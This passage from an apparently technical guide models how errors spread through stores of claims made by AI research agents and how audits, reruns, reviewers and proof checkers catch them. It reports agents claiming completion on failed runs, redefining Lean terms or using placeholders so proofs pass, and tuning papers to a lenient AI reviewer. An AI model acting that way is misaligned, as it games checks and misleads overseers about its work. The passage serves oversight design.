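A loop that made none of these four errors would still produce false findings, because a useless idea sometimes passes a fair test by luck. How many depends heavily on how many of the ideas were good in the first place. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, set out the calculation in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, let power be the chance that a test detects a true effect, and let α be the chance that it reports an effect where there is none. Then:

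share of positive findings that are true = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

Ioannidis wrote the formula in terms of the odds that a hypothesis is true, R = π / (1 − π), which gives the same answer.

Suppose 10% of the hypotheses are true, power is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and the tests detect 80 of them. The other 900 are false, and 45 of those pass by chance. The store therefore receives 125 positive findings, of which 80 (64%) are true. The other 36% are false even though every agent followed the rules. If half the hypotheses had been true, 94% of the positive findings would be true.

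The 5% figure is too low for many research agents. It applies when an agent uses a proper significance test, but an agent that tunes a training run may count any higher score as an improvement. If it compares one noisy run with the change to one without, a useless change raises the score about half the time. Replacing 5% with 50% in the formula, and keeping the other values the same, lowers the share of true findings to 15%.

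Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. Invented numbers, selected runs and misread results can all contribute to it. The formula becomes:

share true = π(power + u(1 − power)) / [π(power + u(1 − power)) + (1 − π)(α + u(1 − α))]

With the original figures and u = 0.2, the share of true findings falls from 64% to 28%.

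An operator can in principle work out π from the loop's own log if agents record failures as well as successes. Without bias, the share of all tests that come out positive is π × power + (1 − π) × α. In the first example this share is 12.5%, and solving for π gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 10%, which matches the value used in that example.

Bias makes this estimate badly wrong. When u is 0.2, 30% of the tests come out positive. An operator who assumed there was no bias would conclude that a third of the hypotheses were true and that 89% of the positive findings were sound, when in fact 28% are. A loop with a remarkably high success rate may be reporting badly, and the operator can't tell from the log whether it is, so somebody has to check some of the claims.

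### Auditing a random sample

The direct method is to draw claims at random and check each one as thoroughly as possible. Suppose an auditor checks 100 claims and finds no errors. If 3% of the store were false, a random sample of 100 would still contain no false claims about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the audit rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. In a store of 10,000 claims, about 300 could still be false. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors.

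The sample has to be random. Auditing the claims that agents use most may be a sensible way to prevent damage, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the rest. Claims from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, since one mislabelled log can make a whole table wrong. A hundred claims from five papers therefore give a much less precise estimate of the store's error rate than a hundred claims from a hundred papers. For this reason, Alfaqeeh and colleagues resampled whole papers when they calculated the uncertainty of their weighted estimates.

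The auditor also needs to decide what counts as an error before starting. Comparing a claim with the agent's files can show that a number came from the run the paper names, but the experiment may still have been flawed. This kind of audit estimates how many claims lack support. To estimate how many are false, the operator also has to replicate some of the sample.

### Measuring the auditor with planted errors

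The 3% limit assumes that the auditor never misses an error, but even careful people do. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the main annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels and agreed with them 75% of the time. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the first pass had probably been too lenient.

Models need the same test. Ding and colleagues note that when the developers of ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, had GPT-4 evaluate its own results, it could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. A current model does better but still misses many errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same guide and evidence excerpts as the human annotators, and it caught 34 of the 53 unsupported numbers (64%).

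An operator can measure an auditor's detection rate by planting errors. The operator alters 50 sound claims to make them false, mixes them with ordinary claims, and gives the auditor the whole set without identifying the altered ones. If the auditor catches 35 of the 50, its detection rate is 70%. Suppose the same auditor finds 12 real errors in a random sample of 100 claims. Those 12 are about 70% of the errors in the sample, so it probably contained about 12 / 0.7 ≈ 17.

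The same correction applies when an audit finds no errors. If the audit detects 70% of errors, finding none in 100 claims rules out error rates above about 4.3%, compared with 3% if detection were perfect.

The estimate of 17 is imprecise because both the 35 and the 12 could easily have come out differently by chance. Allowing for both gives a range of about 10 to 30 errors per 100 claims. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12, so planting more errors would narrow the range only slightly, and a larger audit would help more.

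The calculation also rests on several assumptions, most importantly that the planted errors resemble the real ones. An impossible accuracy or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist is easy to plant, but an auditor will catch most of these. A number taken from a run with the wrong seed is harder to spot and probably far more common. If the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones, the detection rate will be too high and the estimated number of errors too low.

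Luo and colleagues found that their auditor detected some types of error more often than others. They built it on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and tested it on agent projects with known flaws, some of which they had planted. In one case they rewrote the code so that the training data included the test data. Given the paper, code and logs, the auditor caught 83% of the projects with leaked data but only 67% of those that had selected their results after the fact. An operator who tested this auditor only on planted leaks would overestimate the share of errors it catches in a store where selection was the main problem.

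A good way to get realistic errors is to reuse mistakes that people have already found in the same loop. These are still an imperfect sample, because the mistakes nobody has noticed are probably harder to find.

It also matters whether the errors the auditor reports are real. The auditor built by Luo and colleagues caught 78% of the flawed cases overall but also flagged 30% of the sound ones, so it would raise about 30 alarms per 100 claims in a store with no flaws at all. The simplest solution is for a person to confirm every alarm before counting it. If that takes too long, the operator can correct for false alarms:

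true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If this auditor flagged 40 of 100 claims, the estimate would be (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.78 − 0.30), or about 21%. When the auditor saw only the papers, it caught 47% of the flawed cases and flagged 44% of the sound ones. Those rates are too close for the formula to give a useful estimate, and auditing more papers would not make up for the missing logs.

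The auditor must not be able to recognise the planted claims by their style or timestamps, or because a different model wrote them. The planted claims must also never reach the working store, where another agent might build on them before anyone removed them. The safest place for them is a separate copy of the store that only the auditor can read. The operator needs to repeat the test after changing the auditor or the model that the research agents run on, since a new research model may make mistakes that the old planted errors don't resemble.

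## Calculating how far an error spreads

An audit measures the share of a store's claims that are unsound at the time of the audit. That share can change quickly because agents will use some of those claims as premises for new ones. How it changes depends mainly on how many premises a claim needs and how well the store checks new claims.

### A single chain

The simplest case is a chain in which every step relies on the one before. If each step is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, all n steps are right with probability

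(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 5% per step, a ten-step chain is right about 60% of the time, and a 14-step chain is more likely than not to contain an error. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that even with only one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to have failed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest chain that succeeds with probability s, which is about ln(s) / ln(1 − e) steps. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% increases the longest chain that succeeds at least half the time from 13 steps to 68.

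The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nobody corrects mistakes. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns, and altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, so it may matter less for current research agents.

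The chain formula overstates the harm when other arguments also support a claim. Viteri and DeDeo compare one argument of 2k steps with two independent arguments of k steps, either of which would be enough. The chance of failure falls from 1 − (1 − e)²ᵏ to (1 − (1 − e)ᵏ)². With a 5% error rate and k = 5, it falls from 40% to 5%. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) uses Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion, that confidence in a theorem should keep growing as mathematicians accept more lines of argument for it. But the arguments have to be independent, unlike Agent D's three documents about the training trick.

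The formula understates the harm when one claim has many dependents, because it covers only a single conclusion. In the proofs that Viteri and DeDeo analysed, a few claims had hundreds of times as many direct dependents as the average claim. If 200 results all rest on one claim that has a 5% chance of being false, the expected loss is ten results, the same as if each rested on a separate claim with that error rate. But the actual loss will usually be close to ten with separate claims, while with a shared claim it is either none or all 200.

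The expected loss also rises if the popular claims are the less reliable ones, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found among papers written by people. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid finding does little damage if everyone ignores it, but can misdirect much effort and money once a field accepts it. An operator who can check only a few claims should therefore consider how many results depend on each.

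### Successive generations

Most claims depend on more than one premise, and an error can enter through any of them. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) warns that errors compound when later generations of systems combine and reuse knowledge that nobody has validated. The model below is this reference's own illustration of how fast this could happen, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements.

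Agents produce claims in generations. Each new claim needs two premises from the previous generation and also has a 5% chance of introducing an error of its own. If a share s of the previous generation is sound, both premises are sound with probability s², so the sound share of the new claims is

p = 0.95s²

Without checks, a store that starts out perfect is 95% sound after one generation, 70% after three and 20% after five. The chain formula still applies, but the number of steps roughly doubles with each generation. A claim in the fifth generation depends on 31 pieces of work, counting itself, so its chance of being sound is 0.95³¹, or about 0.20.

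Now suppose that every new claim has to pass an admission check with detection rate c. All the sound claims get in, and so does a share 1 − c of the unsound ones. The sound share of the admitted claims, which becomes s for the next generation, is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The table gives the sound share of the admitted claims for several detection rates and starting points.

| Generation | No check | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.8, starting at 30% | c = 0.8, starting at 25% |
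|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 99% | 32% | 24% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% | 99% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 | 70% | 92% | 98% | 39% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 86% | 98% | 56% | 12% |
| 8 | 0% | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 62% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 4% | 98% | 98% | 0% |

If a check catches 80% of unsound claims, about 98% of the claims in the store stay sound. With this check, the store can recover when only 30% of its claims are sound at the start, but it collapses when only 25% are. A check that catches half of unsound claims only delays the collapse.

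To find where the share settles, set the new share equal to the old one. Zero is always a solution, because a store with no sound claims can't produce any. Dividing by s and rearranging gives the others:

0.95c·s² − 0.95s + (1 − c) = 0

s = [1 ± √(1 − 4c(1 − c)/0.95)] / 2c

At c = 0.8 the solutions are 0.98 and 0.27. A store that starts above 27% moves towards 98%, and one that starts below 27% falls towards zero. At c = 0.5 the number under the root is negative, so zero is the only level at which the store can settle. The threshold lies where the root equals zero, at c = (1 + √0.05)/2, or about 0.61. (The equation has another solution at 0.39, but it would require a sound share above 100%.)

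In general, the threshold is (1 + √e)/2, so it never falls below one half, however careful the agents are. When few claims are unsound, a new claim with two premises is about twice as likely to inherit an error as a claim with one. Without checks, the unsound share would double every generation, so a check has to remove at least half of the unsound claims to stop the share from growing. By the same reasoning, claims with three premises need a detection rate of at least two thirds, and claims with ten premises need at least 90%.

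Agents that make more errors also need a better check. In the eight papers discussed earlier, roughly one number in three lacked proper support. If new claims introduce errors at that rate, the threshold rises to 79%, above the 64% that Claude Opus 5.5 caught in the same study.

A store can still settle at about 82% sound if the check is just above the threshold, but a slightly worse check that falls below it eventually leaves no sound claims. The decline is easy to miss at first. At c = 0.5 the store is still 86% sound after five generations, and an operator might well conclude that the check was working. The rejection rate gives some warning, since it would rise from 2.5% of new claims in the first generation to about 28% in the tenth.

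In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find a threshold in a different setting, where agents working on the same task pass one false claim to each other. The claim spreads at first if β × ρ(A) > δ, where β is the chance that an agent picks it up from a neighbour in one round, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) grows as the network becomes more densely connected. In the networks they tested, the fitted δ was at most 0.025, so agents rarely gave up the claim once they had adopted it.

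### What changes when the assumptions fail

The generation model assumes that a check catches inherited errors as often as new ones, that premises are sound or unsound independently of each other, that the check never rejects a sound claim, and that no claim has alternative support. Real stores will break all four assumptions, and some of these violations will make results worse than the model predicts while others will make them better.

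Inherited errors are probably the most serious problem. A reviewer can find a mistake in a new paper's own analysis but will often accept its premises without checking them. Suppose the check catches 80% of new errors and no inherited ones. The sound share in each generation is then about 0.99s², where s is the share in the previous generation, and a store that starts out perfect is only 7% sound after eight generations. Even if the check caught every new error, a store that started with 2% of its claims unsound would be only 27% sound after six generations.

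A check can also look back at a claim's premises. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) studied how far back it needs to go. The paper's simplest model starts with one false claim. Each new claim builds on one earlier claim, more often a popular one. With some probability, the new claim's author follows the line of premises back a fixed number of links. An author who reaches a false claim marks everything on that line as false, and nobody builds on those claims again.

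The error always dies out if authors check at least six claims in seven and go back at least five links. If they check a quarter of the claims or fewer, it can survive forever no matter how far back they go. If they go back only two links, it can survive at any checking rate below 100%. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open what happens between a quarter and six sevenths. They also show that even rare deep checks help, because any branches of the error that survive stay small compared with the whole store.

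*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extends this to claims with several premises. With three premises per claim, frequent checks that go back only two links can be enough. Extra premises do harm in the generation model, but the simplest version of the paper's model contains only claims that descend from the original error, so another premise can't make anything worse and gives the check another route to a false ancestor. In a real store, an extra premise can both introduce an error and help a check find one.

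In both of these models, a check that finds an error also removes older claims, which an admission check doesn't do. Brandenberger and colleagues still prove that errors can survive forever whenever the chance that an author checks is lower than the chance that a new claim introduces an error.

Premises are often related, for instance when they come from the same paper. In the extreme case, the two premises are either both sound or both unsound, and p becomes 0.95s. A check that catches half of the unsound claims would then keep about 95% of the store sound, and any detection rate above 5% would prevent a collapse. The same holds if one of the two premises always comes from a source that is certainly sound, such as a theorem with a machine-checked proof. An operator who can arrange this needs a much less accurate check.

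Errors that a check repeatedly misses have the opposite effect. A check that catches 80% of errors could be catching every error of most kinds and none of the remaining fifth. Those missed errors would accumulate as if there were no check, and the store would again be only 7% sound after eight generations. Having several copies of the same model vote doesn't solve this. *LEAD* (2026), which studied long sequences of simple reasoning steps, found that majority voting fails once a model is consistently wrong about even one step. Ding and colleagues warn that agreement between research agents may come from shared priors or deference, and recommend a check whose errors are less correlated with the agents' errors, such as an executable test or a held-out measurement.

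False rejections waste work and make a check less effective. If the check catches 80% of unsound claims but also rejects 30% of sound ones, the store still settles at about 96% sound, but only if it starts above 44% instead of 27%. The minimum detection rate also rises from 61% to 73%.

Errors spread much less when claims have alternative support. Suppose each claim has two separate support sets of two premises each, so that it fails only if it introduces an error itself or if both sets contain an unsound premise. Then p = 0.95(1 − (1 − s²)²), and the sound share of the store settles at about 93% with no check at all, provided it starts above 69%. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues contrast science, where nobody designs the network of results, with John von Neumann's work on unreliable computers, whose designer could duplicate faulty parts. The operator of a research loop is more like the designer,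 because they can tell agents to establish an important result in two different ways before others use it.

The model also keeps the error rate at 5% forever, and this is probably too optimistic for a loop that is running out of good ideas. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse systems that generate candidates, verify them and keep the ones that pass. Let M be the share of candidates that are valid and new, U the share that are invalid, r the chance that the verifier accepts a valid candidate and δ the chance that it accepts an invalid one. When new discoveries are rare enough that duplicates within a batch hardly matter, the invalid share of what the system newly accepts is about

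δU / (rM + δU)

Suppose half of the candidates are invalid, and the verifier accepts 5% of those and all of the valid ones. When 10% of candidates are new and valid, 20% of the additions are invalid. When only 1% are new and valid, 71% of the additions are invalid, even though the verifier is just as accurate. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The verifier's false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.5% to bring the invalid share back to 20%. A verifier that worked well in the first month of a project may therefore be inadequate later, when most of the easy discoveries have been made.

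### When negative results go missing

In the generation model, each claim gets a single check, when it enters the store. Agents may also test a claim again later, but this should expose false claims only if the failed tests reach the store. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when many failed tests go unreported.

In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. As before, α is the false-positive rate, and β is the chance that a test of a true claim comes out negative. Researchers publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, without realising that some negative results are missing. Testing stops when belief is high enough for everyone to accept the claim as fact or low enough for them to reject it.

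If α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, a positive result is 0.6/0.05 = 12 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Out of 100 tests of a false claim, about 5 will be positive and 95 negative. If researchers publish all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives, readers see 5 positives and 9 or 10 negatives, and the odds rise about 67-fold. Readers become almost certain of a false claim even though most of the published results contradict it. If researchers publish a fifth of the negatives, the odds fall about 55-fold.

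Published results push belief in a false claim downwards, on average, when

ρ > α ln((1 − β)/α) / [(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β)]

For these error rates, the break-even negative publication rate is about 15%. Nissen and colleagues put the rate needed in practice at about 20%, because a chance run of positive results can still get a false claim accepted when published results lower confidence in it only slightly on average. When they lowered β to 0.2, many false claims still became accepted facts if the negative publication rate was below 20% or 30%, depending on how much evidence readers demanded. Real rates can be lower. The paper cites a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative.

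Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve the problem. If the average publication pushes belief the wrong way, a stricter standard only lets more misleading publications accumulate first. Publishing more of the negative results as a claim gains acceptance does help. In this model, true claims are rarely at risk, and withholding negative results showed no advantage at any stage.

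The model leaves out some ways false claims fail in real science. Researchers may lose interest in a claim before anyone accepts it, and an accepted falsehood may conflict with other findings. Nissen and colleagues also limit their conclusions to modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies. That description probably fits a typical claim in an agent store quite well. But negative results needn't go missing if the operator requires automatic logs.

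Complete records are not enough if the tests are poor. Nissen and colleagues also consider a case where readers assume a false-positive rate of 5% but the real rate is 25%, for instance because researchers tried several analyses and reported the best. With β = 0.2, the break-even point rises from 9% to 59%. An agent that counts any higher score as an improvement has a false-positive rate of about 50%. If other agents assume the rate is 5%, belief in a false claim will tend to rise even when the store contains every negative result.

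## Choosing what a result must pass before others may use it

In the model of successive generations, a store stayed mostly sound only if its admission check caught more than about 61% of unsound claims. An operator can choose from five kinds of check, listed here roughly in order of effort: comparing the reported number with the log, comparing the code with the text, rerunning the code, asking a reviewer whether the conclusion follows, and checking a proof with a proof assistant.

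Agent A's claim about easy training examples would pass the first three checks. The log contains both scores, the code puts the easy examples first, and a rerun with the same seeds gives the same two points. A reviewer who asked how many runs A had compared could stop the claim. A proof assistant couldn't help, because the claim isn't a theorem. The less demanding checks are still worth running on every claim, since they catch other mistakes and leave fewer claims for the reviewer.

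### A record of the run

The easiest check is whether the experiment left any evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates. Before a task starts, the agents write down what would prove success: an identifier for the run, the files it should produce and the measures it should log. The first gate rejects this plan if anything is missing or filled in with a placeholder. After the run, the second gate looks up the identifier in MLflow, a program that records experiments, and checks that the run finished and the files exist.

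Chen tried this on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. When the system had no gates and was only told to criticise its own work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of these claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. Total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

The comparison probably overstates the gates' benefit. Logging was optional in the version without them, so a missing record doesn't prove that the agent skipped the work. Chen also tested the second gate alone and counted two false claims against it, although the gate had stopped both. The first gate helped mainly by catching bad plans before they used up computing time. But the task it blocked had passed when the second gate worked alone.

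An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence, even with newer models. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite *FrontierChallenge*, a 2026 benchmark of complete scientific workflows that ran ten models in the coding program Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (76%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

A result can have a log record that doesn't match what the paper reports. EviBound checks a logged value only if the plan requires it, and then only checks that the value lies within an allowed range. If the plan allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%, a paper could report 94.3% when the log contains 76.2%, the mismatch Chen uses to introduce the problem. A better check would compare the reported number with the logged one and confirm that the run, metric and seed also match, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were in the files but belonged to something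 else. Even this check would not catch an agent that logs an invented value.

### Code that does what the text says

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that searches for better machine-learning models. AutoSOTA had released 188 repositories, each with a report, code and results. The auditors could not check 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the other 96, three Claude models suggested possible problems and three of the researchers verified each one.

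They found inconsistencies between code and report in 28 of the 96. In ten cases the code ran a substantially different algorithm from the one in the report, and in seven the test data or its labels had leaked into training or tuning. Only one repository contained hard-coded results. (The count also includes six lesser problems, such as undocumented settings.)

One report said a new method had reduced the error in estimating a treatment's effect from 0.1829 to 0.1539. It credited the gain to features based on how likely each person was to receive the treatment, but the code used a different technique. An agent that needed only a better score could perhaps have used this result, but one that used the report to explain the improvement would have gotten a false explanation.

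Models can do this kind of audit, but some reject far too much. Shen and colleagues compared their system, ReAgent, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and with Static-Audit, which they adapted from the auditor by Luo and colleagues. All three ran on GPT-5.4. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall the paper reports, and the last two columns show what a store would contain if it admitted every repository the auditor did not flag.

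| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories caught | Consistent repositories flagged | Admitted | Inconsistent among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | 2 | 0 |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 57 | 5 (9%) |

Codex flagged 68% of the inconsistent repositories and 69% of the consistent ones, so the store would have been no cleaner than if Codex had picked repositories at random. An operator who measures only the detection rate would miss this, because 68% appears to clear the 61% threshold. Static-Audit kept out every inconsistent repository by flagging nearly all repositories.

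### Running the code again

A rerun can expose invented numbers and code that never worked, but not a fault still in the code, such as the swapped columns in Geoffrey Chang's laboratory. It is also a much weaker test of the claim than repeating the experiment with new data.

In the AutoSOTA audit, 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers. Eight of those 33 (24%) had code that didn't match the report, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). A successful rerun was therefore weak evidence that the code matched the report. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code.

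A failed rerun is also hard to interpret. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could not run the full procedure. In another case, Codex simplified an experiment to save computing time and then wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the result. ReAgent ran the official version and got exactly the reported score.

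A rerun that could not take place therefore needs its own category, which Shen and colleagues call "blocked". Counting it as a failure would reject results for reasons unrelated to whether they are true, while counting it as a pass would let an agent avoid the check by leaving out a file.

### Reviewers

Whether a conclusion follows from an experiment usually takes judgement, and people are worse at this than the prestige of peer review suggests. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three trials in which researchers planted errors in a manuscript and sent it to reviewers:

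- Godlee and colleagues (1998) had 221 reviewers, who found two of eight weaknesses on average. 16% found none.
- Baxt and colleagues (1998) had 203 reviewers, who found about a third of ten major errors. 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.
- Schroter and colleagues (2008) had 522 reviewers, who found 2.6 of nine major errors on average. Short training helped only modestly.

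These rates are far below 61%. If three reviewers each caught 30% of unsound claims independently, they would catch 66% between them (1 − 0.7³), but only if the operator rejected every claim that any of them objected to. The reviewers in these trials judged manuscripts, and a reviewer with the code and logs may well do better.

Model reviewers detect some kinds of error very well and others poorly. In a 2026 test by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, automated verifiers with access to the logs detected nearly all planted execution failures, but fewer mismatches between paper and code. Agents that reviewed 72 student projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Many of the human reviewers in that trial also failed at interpretation, so a loop that replaces people with models may still be weak there. Human review is also an imperfect standard.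 An agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors in both.

Agents may also learn to satisfy a particular reviewer. ScientistTwo, a research system from Google, uses an AI reviewer inside its pipeline, and that reviewer accepted 92% of its papers. A second reviewer, which the developers had kept out of development, accepted 72%. The first reviewer may be more lenient, but a system that revises its papers until a reviewer approves will also tend to fix what that reviewer notices and leave the rest. While they write, agents therefore shouldn't be able to consult the reviewer that decides whether others may use their results.

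### Why nine reviewers can be worth two

Adding reviewers seems an obvious remedy, and with models it costs little. It works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of every pair of reviewers have the same correlation ρ, then n reviewers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from averaging. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single score. With correlated scores the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the formula gives the number of independent scores that would have the same variance. If ρ is 0, every reviewer counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one reviewer.

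Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that nine model judges were worth about two independent votes. If nine judges with correlation ρ are worth 9 / (1 + 8ρ) independent votes, this result implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth no more than 1/ρ, or about 2.3 votes. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the same nine judges worth five votes.

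The difference greatly affects how often an error gets past every reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 36% of the unsupported numbers in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Nine independent reviewers with that miss rate would all miss the same error about once in 10,000 times, while two would both miss it 13% of the time. The formula describes averages, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how often a whole correlated panel would miss an error, but once in 10,000 is certainly too low.

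Kohli's judges came from seven model families and their errors were still not independent, so using models from several developers is not enough. Giving reviewers different jobs probably helps more. One could trace numbers to the logs without reading the argument, while another looks for explanations that the experiment did not rule out. Human reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, which may mean that a second reviewer often notices something the first did not, although journals regard the weak agreement as a defect.

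### Proof assistants

Mathematics has a much stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Most of the effort goes into writing the proof in this form. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

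Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant. For example, the statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true but uninformative, because there are no such numbers. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a similar case in kinetic theory, where Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions and a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function.

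Lean, a proof checker, can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended result if an agent changes a definition. For example, an agent that has to prove that a program sorts lists could define "sorted" so that every list qualifies. In one swarm of research agents in 2026, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. Agents can also use a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof, and an audit in another study rejected 19 of 44 proofs for this reason. Placeholders are easy to catch because Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a proof, but an altered definition doesn't appear on that list.

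Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the text. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. An operator can assign it to agents and have someone recheck a random sample to estimate how often the agents are wrong.

A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. The company's announcement said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to experts who spoke to Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The theorems may still be correct, but other agents can also build on a claim of novelty, so that claim needs a literature search.

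### The 722 manuscripts

A later release by OpenAI, on 6 October 2026, was far larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean.

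OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The error had therefore spread to two dependent manuscripts before publication. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements and hypotheses. It says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

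Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have checked all 722 in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total. When OpenAI corrects a manuscript, it keeps the earlier version public. This helps auditors, but an agent that saved the first version could keep using it.

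### Refusing entry or adding a label

OpenAI could have held back everything without a Lean proof. That would have stopped an argument that fails because of a wrong sign, but it would also have withheld more than half of the main results, many of them probably correct.

A store that required consistent code and a successful rerun would have admitted 25 of the 188 AutoSOTA repositories. It would have kept out the 28 with known inconsistencies, along with 135 others in which nobody had found any. For 43 of those 135, the rerun had not confirmed the reported numbers, so excluding some of them was right. Nobody could check the other 92. Human science would not do much better under such a rule. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which Stodden, Seiler and Ma requested data and code for 204 *Science* papers and reproduced the findings of about one in four.

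Even the comparison with the log can be too strict. The automatic checker in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues confirmed 23% of the reported numbers. A store that admitted only those would keep out about 97% of the unsupported numbers, but it would also reject about two thirds of the supported ones. (These figures come from only eight papers.)

The alternative is to admit such claims with a visible "unverified" label. Whether this pays depends on what an agent gains by not waiting. Let q be the chance that the claim is sound, d the days of work an agent saves by using it now, and w the days it wastes if the claim turns out to be unsound. Using the claim early is worthwhile if

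q × d > (1 − q) × w

If four in five unverified claims are sound, starting before the check is worthwhile only when d is more than a quarter of w. If only two in three are sound, d has to be more than half of w. An agent with other useful work to do saves little by starting early, so d can be small even when the check takes months.

This calculation assumes that agents who used the claim will find out if it fails, and that the label stays attached until then. Labels are easily lost. For example, the scientists Greenberg studied cited hypotheses as facts. The store's software should therefore attach the label and pass it on to every result that depends on the claim and has no other sufficient support.

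The operator also needs to limit how far agents can build on unverified work. In the model of successive generations, a store without checks was still 86% sound after two generations but declined quickly after that. A reasonable starting rule would let agents go two steps beyond the last checked claim before they must wait for a check. If the error rate is higher than the model's 5%, the safe limit may be one step.

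A label is more useful if it lists the checks a claim has passed. From the label "Number matches the log, code not yet compared with the text", another agent would know that it could cite the score of the treatment-effect method but shouldn't rely on the explanation. A claim that has failed a check should be withheld from other agents until somebody repairs it.

Refusal is also the better default for anything that many later results will depend on, such as a shared baseline, a data-processing script or the checker itself. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, one faulty checker left 81 results without justification. Waiting a few days for a proper review would have done less harm.

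## Fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before the experiment runs

An admission check can only examine the analysis that an agent submits. If the agent tried five analyses and kept the one that worked, the result can pass every check on the log, the code and the rerun and still be due to chance. Preregistration addresses this by committing the agent to one analysis before anyone knows which one would work.

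### The arithmetic of many analyses

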